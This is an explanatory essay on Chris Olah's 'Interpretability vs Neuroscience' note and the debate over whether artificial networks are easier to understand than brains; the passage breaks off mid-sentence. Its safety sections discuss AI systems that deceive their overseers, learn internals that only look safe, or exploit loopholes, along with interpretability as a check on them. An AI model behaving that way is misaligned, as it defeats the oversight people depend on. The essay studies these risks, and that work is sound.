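# Chris Olah's "Interpretability vs Neuroscience": are artificial networks easier to understand than brains?

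## What Olah's note says

Chris Olah studies the internal parts of trained artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind modern AI, to work out how they compute their outputs. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, an AI company Olah co-founded, counts him among the first to attempt it systematically. On 12 March 2021 Olah posted *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a short essay on why he finds his job so much easier than a neuroscientist's. It lists six practical advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains, and adds a moral one. Olah writes that he knows little about actual neuroscience.

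Neuroscientists have studied the human brain for decades and, in Olah's words, have "only started to understand" it. If artificial networks were just as hard to study, the outlook for understanding them would be poor. Olah lists reasons to think they are easier.

### Neurons, weights and gradients

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in numbers from other neurons (or, at the first layer, from the pixels of an image), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Most of Olah's examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. There the function turns negative sums into zero:

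activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The activation is the number that the neuron outputs for a given input. A positive weight means that one neuron excites another, a negative weight means that it inhibits the other, and the size of the weight sets how strongly. A gradient is how much a tiny change in each input or weight would affect some quantity, such as one neuron's activation. Because the whole network is ordinary arithmetic, a computer can work out these effects exactly and with little computation. A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into the field.

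Living neurons are much harder to record and manipulate. Neuroscientists push fine electrodes into brain tissue to pick up electrical pulses, or make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope. In humans, they mostly rely on scanners outside the skull, which blur together the activity of very many cells. To manipulate neurons, they use drugs, electric current and surgery. Since the 2000s they have also used optogenetics, which adds a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that light can switch them on or off.

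### Recording and wiring

The list in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* begins with recording. A neuroscientist can record from only so many neurons, has limited choice over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can run it on as many inputs as computing time allows and save every activation. Olah says it is not unusual to work with the responses of every neuron in a network to millions of natural stimuli. These recordings contain no noise, and nothing in the network fatigues with use, as synapses do. A researcher who forgot to measure something can go back to the same neurons and find them unchanged. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, points to a decade of major advances in recording from brains at both larger and finer scales. But nobody can yet record every neuron in a human brain.

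The second advantage Olah describes is that an artificial network's connections and weights are all available in a file. Mapping which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, to produce a connectome, takes an enormous amount of work. The connectome of the whole fly brain comprises 2.7 million cell-to-cell connections and roughly 150 million synapses, the individual junctions, according to The Transmitter. Olah points out that even a finished connectome would leave out the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits.

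Olah had made the same remark five weeks earlier in *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021). He and his seven collaborators observed that a connectome shows neuroscientists only which weights are not zero, and imagined that neuroscientists would badly want to know the values too. They complained that people who can easily get an artificial network's weights hardly ever look at them, apart from those in the first layer.

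Olah claims more than access when he writes that a patient researcher can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights". For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to the absence of colour. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it is active only when they are inactive, in effect computing NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). The weights of a car detector in the same network favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, matching the layout of a car.

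Such readings work only if the researcher already knows what the input neurons detect. Voss and colleagues acknowledged this, comparing the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program in which every instruction is visible but the variables have no names. They wrote that every activation, weight and gradient is easy to observe, and that the hard part is determining what the values represent. They usually looked only at the largest weights, without knowing how much the many smaller ones mattered.

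Weights can also be misleading across several layers. InceptionV1 contains boundary detectors that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. If a researcher multiplies the weights through the layer in between to see how fine texture two layers back affects such a detector, the positive and negative effects cancel. The detector appears to have no link to fine texture, even though fine texture strongly excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others.

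### Weight-tying, in numbers

Olah thinks people underrate his third advantage, weight-tying, a design choice that forces many neurons to share the same weights. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images before 2021, each detector has a copy at every position in the picture. An edge detector in the top left corner does the same calculation as its copy in the bottom right, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all.

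The first layer of InceptionV1 shows how much work this saves. By the dimensions that Szegedy and colleagues give, it has 64 detectors, each copied over a grid of 112 by 112 positions. That makes 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 neurons, of which only 64 are distinct. Deeper in the network the grid shrinks and the number of detectors grows:

| Layer of InceptionV1 | Grid | Distinct neurons | Neurons with copies |
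|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Second convolution, narrow stage | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 |
| Second convolution, main stage | 56 × 56 | 192 | 602,112 |
| Inception block 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| Inception block 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| All five | | 1,056 | 2,182,656 |

Olah and his collaborators call these five layers the network's early vision. The count leaves out 272 neurons in narrow stages inside the two Inception blocks, where the network compresses its signals. Voss and colleagues often skipped such stages because neurons there tend to respond to several unrelated things. Olah writes that weight-tying often cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. That is true of InceptionV1's first layer, where the factor is 12,544, but over all five layers the factor is about 2,000.

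Olah's note then compares the network with the brain. Human V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1, "very expansively defined", has only about 1,000. The V1 figure is sound if it refers to one hemisphere, for which BioNumbers' *Average number of neurons in the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere* gives 140 million, with a range of 90 to 200 million. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 150 million includes every cell, while the 1,000 counts copies of the same neuron only once. If the copies are included, the network has about 2.2 million neurons in early vision, and V1 has about 70 times as many, rather than 150,000 times.

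This only partly weakens the point. V1 also repeats similar edge detectors across the field of view, so a neuroscientist who could sort its cells into types would have far fewer than 150 million things to explain. But nothing in a brain forces two cells to have identical weights, as the designers of InceptionV1 did for its repeated neurons. The neuroscientist has to find out by experiment how alike the cells are. The comparison therefore overstates how much simpler the network is, but it gives a fair idea of the labour. A small team can look at all 1,056 neurons one by one, and Olah's did, though many of the neurons got only a few minutes each. The comparison also includes a wider range of features from the network than from V1, since the five layers counted detect object boundaries and even, crudely, small heads.

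### Building a stimulus from noise

A neuron that is active whenever a picture contains a dog might be detecting dog heads, ears, eyes, partings in the fur, or something unrelated to dogs that happens to appear in the same photographs. Olah calls separating correlation from causation one of the thorniest problems in his work. Researchers also have no list of what a neuron might plausibly detect, so they cannot simply design an experiment to choose between two hypotheses.

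Olah's fourth advantage is feature visualization, which builds an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method uses gradients, which he doesn't list as a separate advantage. Starting from an image of random noise, the computer calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly. After many rounds, a picture emerges. Olah argues that whatever appears in it is there because it made the neuron fire more. For example, if the neuron were actually detecting a watermark in the corner of dog photographs, the method would draw a watermark.

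He adds an important caveat and refers readers to an earlier article, *Feature Visualization*, in which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explained that the plain procedure does not work. It produces a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in real photographs. To get a readable picture, researchers have to add constraints, such as a penalty on fine patterns, small random shifts of the image between steps, or a second network that has learned what natural images look like. Weak constraints give pictures that are less connected to how the network behaves in use, while strong ones give realistic pictures whose content may come partly from the constraint rather than the neuron.

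In the same 2017 article, the method produced a picture for one neuron in InceptionV1 that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and his co-authors generated several pictures at once, optimizing them to differ from one another, some had no eyes. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of about the right colour. The eyes in the first picture did not prove that the neuron needed eyes to activate. Olah therefore goes too far in the 2021 note when he writes that a neuron whose visualization is a complete dog head must be detecting an entire dog head.

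Neuroscientists cannot compute gradients through a living neuron, so some train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses, build an image that excites this stand-in, and show the image to the animal. Olah finds this work very interesting but doubts that it establishes causation as well as his own method does, because the image may contain things that excite the stand-in but that the living neuron does not require. The fur neuron suggests that a milder form of this doubt applies to his method too.

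The method fails on some networks. Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried it on a network trained to play a video game called CoinRun. No matter what they varied, they got only featureless clouds of colour past the first layer. They thought this was because the game requires little visual ability, so the network could rely on small configurations of pixels that behave unpredictably outside the game.

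### Switching neurons off

Ablation means switching off a neuron or other part to see what changes. Optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, gave neuroscientists a way to do this temporarily in living animals, and Olah acknowledges it as a major advance. In an artificial network, ablation takes a line of code. Researchers can set any activation to zero or another value and can also change single weights, which gives them finer control than optogenetics does.

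In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied networks that generate pictures, including outdoor scenes of churches. They used a separate program to mark the trees in each picture and looked for neurons that were active in the same places. This showed only a correlation, so to test for a cause they forced groups of these neurons to zero, then forced them on, and measured the difference in the average area of tree. Objects tended to depend on several neurons together, and a layer has too many possible groups to try one by one, so they used gradients to search for the group with the largest effect. As they switched off more of the tree neurons, more of the trees disappeared, while the buildings stayed.

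Olah's second case is a network that plays the game CoinRun. Hilton and colleagues edited its weights by hand to blind it to particular hazards, then tested each version on 10,000 levels. The original network lost 0.37% of levels to buzzsaws. After an edit aimed at buzzsaws, it lost 12.76% to them, with no measurable change in its other failures. An edit aimed at enemies moving left raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%; enemies can change direction. Olah correctly reports that the edits left the network's other abilities intact, but he does not mention that the blindness was partial. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network must still have been detecting buzzsaws in some way that nobody had found.

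In the third study, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) took a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves, worked out how the network builds them from simpler line detectors, and then made a replacement by setting the weights by hand. The handmade neurons responded much as the originals do over a range of curvatures and orientations, and Olah describes splicing the replacement into the model. Rebuilding a neuron is a harder test of understanding than ablation, or switching it off, because it requires knowing what the neuron computes.

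### One network for everybody

Different laboratories that study mice work with different animals. When a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, colleagues elsewhere can look for similar ones in their own animals, but they cannot examine that neuron. Its discoverer will soon lose access to it too, because probes have to come out, animals die, human volunteers go home, and the neurons themselves change over time.

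The sixth advantage in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* is that copies of an artificial network are identical. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 447 in layer 4c of the standard InceptionV1 is a car detector, and anyone can download the network and check. He mentions recognising by eye which neurons a colleague at another institution had used in an image posted on Twitter. He uses the anecdote to illustrate "footholds", his term for thousands of neurons that researchers understand fairly well, with known connections between them. The next person can start from these. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, so thousands would be a good part of the network.

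Olah's bonus advantage is a moral one. He cares intensely about animal welfare, and though he accepts that the benefits of research can outweigh the suffering of animals, he is glad not to have to make that judgement for each experiment. He adds in an aside that it is worth thinking critically about whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration themselves. If they did, this advantage would shrink, and researchers might be less free to ablate and edit networks at will. For readers who do not share his values, he mentions the more practical benefit of not having to apply to an ethics board.

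### How much Olah claims

Near the top of the note, Olah says that if researchers are to make rapid progress on artificial networks when neuroscientists have made such slow progress on brains, they should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". He does not predict when anyone will understand a network, or promise that anyone will. His boldest claim is that researchers who have all the connections and weights have, in principle, everything they need to reason their way through a network, though he immediately adds that this is tricky.

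In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (October 2021), Olah wrote that he had once thought the similarities between artificial networks and brains were superficial. He changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. He still advised paying careful attention to the differences, and named access to all of a network's weights as a major one. He called the piece a rough note and warned that he might not stand by it after more thought.

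Almost everything on the 2021 list supports the modest claim that artificial networks are easier to experiment on than brains. Olah plainly hopes that people will also understand them sooner, and he offers the examples from InceptionV1 as early signs of this. He does not discuss in the note whether anyone will understand them well enough, and soon enough, to make AI safe.

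## The case for optimism: easier experiments, faster understanding

People who draw hope from the contrast between networks and brains make different claims. Some say only that networks are easier to experiment on. Others say that people will therefore understand networks sooner than brains, and others say that this understanding will come in time to make AI safe.

Easier experiments lead to earlier understanding only if a shortage of data is the main thing holding neuroscientists back and networks are not inherently harder to understand than brains. If neuroscientists mostly lack theory, better access will help much less. For earlier understanding to make AI safe, it has to cover the right things, such as whether a system is deceiving its users. It also has to arrive before AI becomes dangerous, and it could come too late even if researchers understand networks fifty years before they understand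 brains.

### Brains as a yardstick

Olah made this comparison to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote, given by video link to Cosyne, a computational and systems neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He asked that the talk not go on YouTube, so this account relies on one attendee's notes, published as *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to the notes, Olah appealed to the audience to help explain what AI companies are making. He argued that language models, the networks behind chatbots, are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out brains either. The attendee, a neuroscientist, agreed, for reasons much like those in Olah's 2021 note.

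Artificial networks being easier to understand than brains doesn't mean that anyone will succeed in understanding them. Failure would also be bad news for understanding brains. Olah told the audience that they had "two to three years" to make a difference to the impact of AI. On that schedule, understanding networks before brains would be nowhere near enough.

A 2021 online exchange among AI safety researchers started instead from the similarities between networks and brains. One researcher, who had written a post about modularity (the tendency of networks to divide into parts with separate jobs), proposed that people should expect to understand large networks in roughly the ways they understand brains, unless they have specific reasons to think otherwise. Another gave reasons much like Olah's and added that nobody could yet even simulate a brain. The first researcher replied that networks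 are modelled on brains, and that both learn over time and spread information over very many units. On this view, brains were a better starting point than simpler kinds of program, and could be used like a forecaster's base rate, which is adjusted for the specific case.

One critic objected that networks may resemble brains more than they resemble other programs without people coming to understand the two in the same ways. Another complained that the proposal was nearly empty, because one could say the same of networks and houses if one allowed for exceptions. The writer eventually weakened the post's opening but still believed the original version.

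Much of this disagreement depends on what "ways" means. One participant suggested that similar models probably work well for brains and networks, and most of the others could have accepted that. That suggestion is about what a good explanation would look like, while Olah's advantages affect how quickly a researcher can test one. Neuroscientists' concepts might apply to networks almost unchanged, with the work going a hundred times faster. Or both fields might lack the concepts they need, in which case faster experiments would only produce more data that nobody can explain.

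### Reading an AI's mind in time

In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah described how he hopes understanding AI systems would help with safety. In the best case, people would understand everything in a powerful system and could be confident that none of it is unsafe. If that proves too hard, they might understand one part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether the system is being manipulative. If even that is too hard, they might still catch some problems some of the time. They could then scrap a bad system and try again, or at least learn how common such problems are as systems become more powerful.

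Even the weaker hopes, which require much less than a complete account of a network, were far from being met. The largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times as many. Olah was optimistic about closing the gap. Larger models might be easier to understand in some respects, and a pattern that recurs throughout a network needs explaining only once. If the stakes were high enough, society might also pay for a great deal of human labour.

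Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called this kind of work "digital neuroscience". He was worried that an AI system that is good at deception would look, from its behaviour, just like an honest one. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky (2022) set out how far researchers might get by looking inside:

- They might fail, because networks keep growing and stay about as hard to learn from as human brains.
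- They might manage "basic mind-reading", and detect that a system's internal beliefs contradict its statements or that it has an aim nobody intended.
- They might follow its reasoning in detail, trace how a worrying aim came about, and make small adjustments until they could verify that it was gone.
- They might be able to rewrite the network directly, without relying on trial-and-error training.

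Karnofsky gave basic mind-reading about even odds of success if AI capable of transforming the world was less than a decade away, and expected it to succeed if there were several decades. He thought the more ambitious outcomes were less likely. Like Olah, he compared interpretability to neuroscience, but he took less for granted and used ordinary neuroscience as an example of what failure would look like. He also warned that developers who keep correcting systems whose internals look unsafe may end up selecting for systems whose internals only look safe, a problem neuroscientists do not face. He guessed that this kind of deception would be quite a bit harder for an AI than simply behaving deceptively.

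In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei credits Olah's research but doesn't mention the 2021 note. He uses the same contrast to recruit, urging neuroscientists in particular to consider the field because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks and some of the conclusions also apply to brains. His aim is an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any faults, and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

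Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, an MRI ready between 2030 and 2035 would be roughly three to nine years late. Amodei calls this a race and proposes ways to improve the odds, including more researchers and laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wants export controls on chips to give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even if they spent a full two-year lead waiting, it would not cover the shortest gap of three years. The plan therefore depends on AI arriving later than Amodei feared or interpretability maturing sooner than he predicted.

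Amodei offered some early evidence that it might. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That supports the more modest hope of catching some problems, but the full scan still seems far off. Researchers had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more, and by that estimate they had found about 3% at most.

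### Control without understanding

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, proposed a way to use easy access to a network to make it safe without anyone having to understand it. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) called brains "black boxes" because nobody can observe most of what happens inside them. Parents therefore have to shape children from outside, by example, reward and punishment. Artificial networks are "white boxes", because developers can read and change every number in them. Belrose believed that nobody had put this argument in writing before. Its facts are largely those of Olah's note, but Belrose drew a different conclusion from them.

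The conclusion rests on gradient descent, the standard method of training a network. A computer calculates how to change every weight to improve some score, adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. If a system were secretly planning to kill its users, the plan would not improve the score. Training tends to favour the simplest solution that scores well, so Belrose expected it to weaken the plan almost surely, even if nobody had noticed the plan.

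Belrose and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, developed the argument later in 2023 in an essay called "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI, objected that there was a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had missed the point, because the argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability and held even if the developers had no idea how the system worked.

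Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, granted in a comment on a reply by Steven Byrnes that developers have white-box access to networks and can run better experiments on them than anyone can on humans. But training rewards outputs that look good to human evaluators, which may not be what the evaluators want. If a subtle deception earns a higher score in training, gradient descent will strengthen it. Developers would then have to recognise the deception some other way, perhaps by finding it in the network, so they would still need to understand the network.

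Byrnes thought both sides should agree that developers have the access to language models that Belrose described, but also that it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why a model answers "apple" rather than "banana". The designers of an aeroplane, by contrast, can usually explain its quirks fairly quickly. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) also warned that some advantages apply only to networks that stay fixed while in use. A future system that keeps learning, as brains do, would change as soon as it read something new, and the results of earlier experiments on it might no longer hold. Belrose replied that researchers can include the learning in their experiments. They could also save a copy at any moment and return to it, but the deployed system would drift away from the one they had studied.

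Soares made a further objection that also applies to Karnofsky's and Amodei's hopes. He accepted that "artificial neuroscience" has significant advantages over the biological kind, and that people could probably work out what is happening inside AI systems. But he expected them to learn how to make the systems more capable, by spotting waste and duplication in the design, before they learned how to make them safe. On this view, rapid progress in understanding could shorten the time available to make AI safe.

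### Electrodes in rats

Two years earlier, in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, Pope (2021) suspected that current networks were harder to interpret than brains, despite being far easier to experiment on, and he found this encouraging. He asked readers to imagine that an alien gives researchers a collection of AI systems, some as clever as a rat and some as clever as a human. The researchers have a few decades to study them, but only with 1960s technology. They can't pause or copy the systems, and they can insert at most ten electrodes into each one, all much larger than the surrounding circuits.

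Most people who know how slowly interpretability has advanced would expect such a project to get nowhere. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current was rewarding and changed the animals' behaviour. Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963, and the effect has appeared in every vertebrate tested so far. Pope offered four candidate explanations for success under such poor conditions:

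- Larger or more robust networks may be easier to interpret. A network with too few neurons has to squeeze several concepts into each, which produces polysemantic neurons, ones that respond to several seemingly unrelated things.
- Brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size. Their neurons have sparser connections and may each represent more complex concepts, their regions specialise, and widespread activity costs them energy.
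- The results may be less impressive than they seem, because of publication bias and overselling. Pope thought this was probably part of the answer.
- Neuroscience may have advantages of its own. More people have worked on brains for longer, and they try to understand them, where AI researchers often give up in advance.

Pope partly blamed dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. If it switches off 10% of them, a concept stored in a single neuron is lost 10% of the time. If any one of three neurons can represent the concept, it is lost only when all three are off, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Dropout therefore pushes a network to spread each concept over several neurons, so a researcher can no longer match one neuron to one concept.

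Pope concluded from all this that capable, readable designs must exist and be easy to find, since evolution found one without selecting for readability, and that engineers who aimed for readability should do better. This follows if brains really are more readable than artificial networks for their size. If neuroscientists have merely worked harder, current networks may be just as readable and need only more effort. If the neuroscientists' results were oversold, there is little to explain.

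The rat experiment also required only a modest understanding of the brain. Olds and Milner found where to apply a current, without learning how the brain computes a reward. Pope counted a system as interpretable if people can change its internal states with useful, predictable effects, and by that standard networks have since proved more interpretable than he feared. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of its model Claude. Amodei recalls that the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

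In the discussion of Pope's essay, one critic attributed the success of crude electrodes to redundancy. Brains have to survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control them, so they keep many spare parts, and an electrode in roughly the right area works. The critic said training compresses networks more, which makes them hard to follow, like a program written to be as short as possible. Pope replied that dropout disrupts networks more than occasional knocks disrupt a brain, and that an animal guarding against parasites shouldn't have reward centres that are so easy to activate. He added that if reliability did make brains readable, more reliable AI should be more readable too. This seems to conflict with his complaint about dropout, which by his own account makes networks both sturdier and harder to read. Redundancy probably helps someone with a blunt electrode find the right region,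 but makes it harder to work out what each neuron does.

In a separate discussion, someone who had spent years studying the brain said its fixed layout makes it easier to understand. The substantia nigra, for example, does much the same job in the same place in different people, and even in different species. A neuron's long-range connections form before birth and shift only slightly afterwards. In an artificial network, a function can sit anywhere or spread over several layers, and may move after retraining. Another participant objected that artificial networks have fixed wiring too, and that changing only the strengths of the connections can greatly change what they do. The first participant favoured building AI from separate modules with deliberately narrow links between them. That would be the sort of readable design Pope hoped for, but developers would have to choose to build it, and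 it would not make existing language models easier to read.

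## Neuroscientists' replies: access is not understanding

Few neuroscientists seem to have answered Olah's note directly. Most of the works discussed here address the same contrast between networks and brains without mentioning the note, and some predate it. These works rarely dispute the facts on Olah's list, but they disagree about how much those facts help.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He and colleagues, 2024) does cite the note. He and colleagues grant that researchers can edit an artificial network directly, but they point out that in neuroscience, recording how single neurons respond to an input often fails to reveal how the whole system computes. Neuroscientists now try to study behaviour, wiring, patterns across many neurons and the responses of single cells together, and He and colleagues want interpretability researchers to do the same.

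Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, grants that researchers have far more access to an artificial network than to *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, and can even intervene in the network's training. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) therefore proposes that neuroscientists try their methods on artificial networks. They would apply a method to a network, form a hypothesis about how the network works, and run the experiment that best tests it, which is often impossible in an animal. If the hypothesis fails, the method has produced only an attractive story.

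Neuroscientists have long assumed that a neuron with a strong, selective response to something must be important for processing it. Several studies of artificial networks found that such selectivity mattered much less than expected, and sometimes went with worse performance. Researchers who fail to explain an artificial network can't blame a region they did not record, as they could with an animal, and Lindsay concluded that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". If so, better access will speed up understanding by less than Olah's list suggests.

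### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that perfect data can still mislead. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, the chip that ran early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. They had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and could record every one at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

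In one experiment they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of about as many others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Each belongs to some small general-purpose part, such as a circuit that adds numbers, and presumably one game depended on that part where the others did not. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that the brain had an area for Donkey Kong.

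The results were accurate and even causal, since the game does fail without that transistor. But it would be a mistake to infer that the transistor is *for* the game. Other standard methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to brightness, although those transistors had no direct role in displaying it. A method that reduces many recordings to a few shared patterns did better. It picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which Jonas and Kording could recognise because they already knew how the chip works.

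Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of the chip, its complete wiring, clean ablations and identical copies, which is most of what Olah lists. Interpretability researchers could reply that they have better tools than the ones that study tested. Nobody in the study traced the wiring to work out what a group of transistors computes, which is how an engineer would find the adder. Olah and his colleagues work more like the engineer. For example, they rebuilt the curve detectors by hand. Lindsay adds that a microprocessor is a poor substitute for a brain. Artificial networks learn, and their units add up weighted inputs in parallel, so methods designed for brains suit them better than they suit a chip.

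This reply is a good one, but it rests partly on the fact that chips are designed. Engineers can read a chip because other engineers built it from standard parts, each with a purpose, and training a network doesn't produce a list of such parts. Interpretability researchers also rely heavily on ablation, and later experiments found that interventions on artificial networks can mislead in much the same way.

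### A hundred lines of code

Kording returned to the problem with Timothy Lillicrap, using trained networks instead of a chip. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote that although people understand the code and the learning rule, and anyone can inspect every number in the network, nobody they knew felt able to grasp how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

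Lillicrap and Kording suspected that this gap is more than temporary. Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short set of rules is known for Go. People have written instruction books for centuries, but however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording thought that recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. At the time, engineers could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand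 the shrunken networks either.

Neuroscientists sometimes hope for a theory like the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure replace the positions of individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording replied that atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of experience going back to birth. They recommended that neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn. Biology has to specify at most about 6 billion bits, the size of the human genome, and much of that is redundant or unrelated to brains. According to The Transmitter, many computational neuroscientists, including Lindsay, made a similar argument in 2019 for explaining brains by their architecture and learning algorithm.

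This kind of understanding is not much use by itself for AI safety. The same hundred lines can produce very different networks from different data, and a safety researcher wants to know what a particular network has learned. If training can yield both an honest system and a deceptive one, the researcher can't tell them apart by reading the training code.

The argument from compression is also weaker against modest aims than against the aim of a complete account. Anyone can understand how to look up a name in a telephone directory, even though the directory can't be compressed very far. Similarly, a network's knowledge of balloons might be a mass of detail while the mechanism that uses such knowledge is fairly simple. Olah's more modest hopes for safety, such as understanding a system's social reasoning well enough to notice manipulation, do not require listing everything the system knows.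 Only experiments can settle whether the mechanism and the knowledge separate that cleanly in a real network.

Lillicrap and Kording said they would change their minds if there were a language for describing networks that let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. The handmade curve detectors of 2021 met that standard for one family of neurons in one image network, which is a start but still very far from writing a whole network. Lindsay thought it reasonable to expect that both networks and brains can be described more briefly than by listing every weight.

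The two men agreed with Olah on the narrower question of which is easier to understand. Two years before he wrote, they had "no doubt" that understanding a network trained on ImageNet would be far easier than understanding a human brain, for much the same reasons as his. But they allowed that real brains might have features that artificial networks lack, such as strong division into modules, that make them easier to explain.

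### Too many combinations

In March 2026, Samuel Gershman, who studies learning and decision-making at Harvard, brought a mathematical objection to a wider audience in *Trading places*, published in The Transmitter. He observed that neuroscientists have become more interested in prediction and machine-learning researchers more interested in causes, with each field borrowing the other's methods. He expected the borrowed methods to run into the same problems in their new fields, one of which is the number of experiments involved.

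Suppose a researcher wants to know which groups of neurons can produce some behaviour with all the others switched off. Each neuron is either on or off, so a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups. Testing every group takes about a million experiments for 20 neurons. For 300 neurons, roughly the number in *C. elegans*, it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Running experiments faster hardly helps, because every extra neuron doubles the number of experiments. A laboratory that works a million times faster than another can cover only about 20 more neurons in the same time.

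Ramaswamy (2019) proved in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* that even a cleverer method than testing every group of neurons cannot be efficient in every case, given a widely held assumption. He imagined an experimenter who knows an animal's connectome, can record or silence any neurons at will, and wants to answer questions such as "What is the smallest group of neurons that is enough for this behaviour?" He showed that a method that always answered such questions quickly could also be used to solve hundreds of notoriously hard computing problems quickly. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. He concluded that the number of experiments must sometimes grow exponentially. This conclusion needs a stronger, though common, assumption, because P ≠ NP rules out only methods whose number of steps grows as a polynomial, such as n² or n³.

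Ramaswamy also noticed that most animals he looked at have more neurons than seconds in their lives. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds and some 86 billion neurons, so one experiment a second would not be enough to test each neuron even once. Olah's advantages remove this limit, since anyone can copy an artificial network and run the copies side by side, but they do not reduce the exponential one.

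Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, carried the analysis over to artificial networks. They studied the multi-layer perceptron, a plain stack of layers that is also a component of the networks behind chatbots. One of their problems asks for a small circuit that can do the whole network's job on a given input. If M is the network, x the input and u the largest size allowed, the task is to find a circuit C in M such that

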